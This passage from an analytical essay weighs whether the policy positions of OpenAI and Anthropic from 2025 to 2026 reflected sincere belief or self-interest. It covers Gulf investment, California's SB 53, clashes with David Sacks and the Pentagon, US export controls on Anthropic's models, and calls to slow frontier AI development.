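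OpenAI's argument for the deal was that a country that builds on American AI is less likely to build on China's, and Altman had proposed sharing the technology with friendly and developing countries. But a friendly autocracy with American chips is fairly obviously the "third option" that he had said did not exist. A sincere belief in democratic AI, strictly understood, does not explain the deal well. Self-interest does, though officials who wanted the Gulf to buy American also played some part.

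Anthropic also compromised. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it, but he thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without the money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic's next funding round that September.

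Amodei still opposed building the largest training centres in the region. He argued that a government can seize or misuse computers on its own soil, while an investor with a small stake has little control. The distinction is sensible, but it also let Anthropic keep the part of its principle that required the least sacrifice. Anthropic clearly acted out of self-interest here, though its beliefs limited how far it went.

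### Anthropic's quarrels with the administration

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. Anthropic still preferred federal rules but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It had made the same argument to Newsom a year earlier, when Biden was president and the White House was not trying to stop states from regulating AI.

A few weeks later Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a rebuttal that stressed how much he agreed with Vice President Vance, Nolan (2025) reports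 in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Anthropic kept supporting the California law because it believed in it, but adapted its tone to satisfy the officials in power.

Anthropic lost more in its dispute with the Pentagon. Early in 2026 it refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. If Anthropic had mainly wanted government contracts, it would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms. It may have gained some customers and recruits who admired the refusal, but it could hardly have counted on that.

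Then the government turned the China argument against Anthropic. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Amodei that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm called the step unprecedented.

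Anthropic disabled both models the same day, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Commerce Department allowed some trusted partners to use them and ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic had asked for export limits on some model weights in 2025, so it could not easily argue that such controls were wrong in principle, and it did not try to. *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, 2026) quotes it as saying that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments", but through a process set by law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A company acting only from self-interest might have attacked government control itself while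 its products were off the market. But a formal process would also have protected Anthropic from a surprise letter, so supporting one was not a sacrifice. Overall, the response fits sincere belief slightly better than self-interest.

The controls also make it less convincing that companies made the race argument only for their own gain. An official who accepts that AI will decide the contest with China has as much reason to control what American AI companies sell as to help them.

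### The calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, some of the people who had urged America to move fast began asking for a way to slow down. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked the government to support an international effort to pace AI development. In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", and Altman agreed.

On 13 September, Sacks, by then chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead". He argued that they had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling them to stop seeking relief from antitrust law and asking for friendly evaluators to police competitors who were not even at the frontier. If the two companies refused to act alone, he wrote, "this was just another bid for regulatory capture".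 He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

Sacks also saw a commercial motive for caution. A company whose model helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack could face enormous claims for damages, and customers prefer products that behave predictably. Europe's strict rules on product liability take effect on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Caution could therefore benefit a company commercially even if it did not believe its own warnings.

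Amodei had answered the charge of capture in August. He wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as a gift to large companies, while most other people see it as a limit on them, and that which view is right depends on the rules. He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026). Readers of a bill can check whether its rules would do that. A testing requirement that applies only to the most powerful models would burden Anthropic and OpenAI first, while a licence that every new competitor needed would help them.

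Anthropic had answered Sacks's challenge to stop alone before he issued it. In its account of a possible pause, as summarised by Fudan University, a single laboratory that stopped would fall behind while its competitors carried on, so the world would be little safer. A pause would need leading laboratories in several countries, in practice including China, and a way to check that they had stopped. The position is consistent, but it is also very convenient for a company, which can call for a slowdown and keep working until everyone agrees. Sacks thought China was very unlikely to join.

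The Internet Governance Project (2026) noted that the two stories conflict, because countries should slow down if AI is so dangerous that the world must act together, but each should move as fast as it can if AI is a race against an adversary. It wrote that many of the leading figures want to believe both. Amodei can hold both views more easily than most, since he had warned about races and asked for tests in 2023, and had always wanted chip controls partly to give democracies time. In his case, the call to slow down points mostly to sincere belief.

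Altman's record is harder to explain that way. He asked for licences in 2023, called mandatory approval disastrous in 2025 and supported a slowdown in 2026. The technology had become far more powerful by then, which is a good reason to change one's mind, but official opinion had also moved. By May 2026, members of the administration who had dismissed fears about AI were starting to share them, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee. All three positions suited a large part of Altman's Washington audience at the time, as one would expect if he was supplying arguments that officials already wanted. However, Sacks's hostile reply shows that not all officials wanted his argument in 2026.
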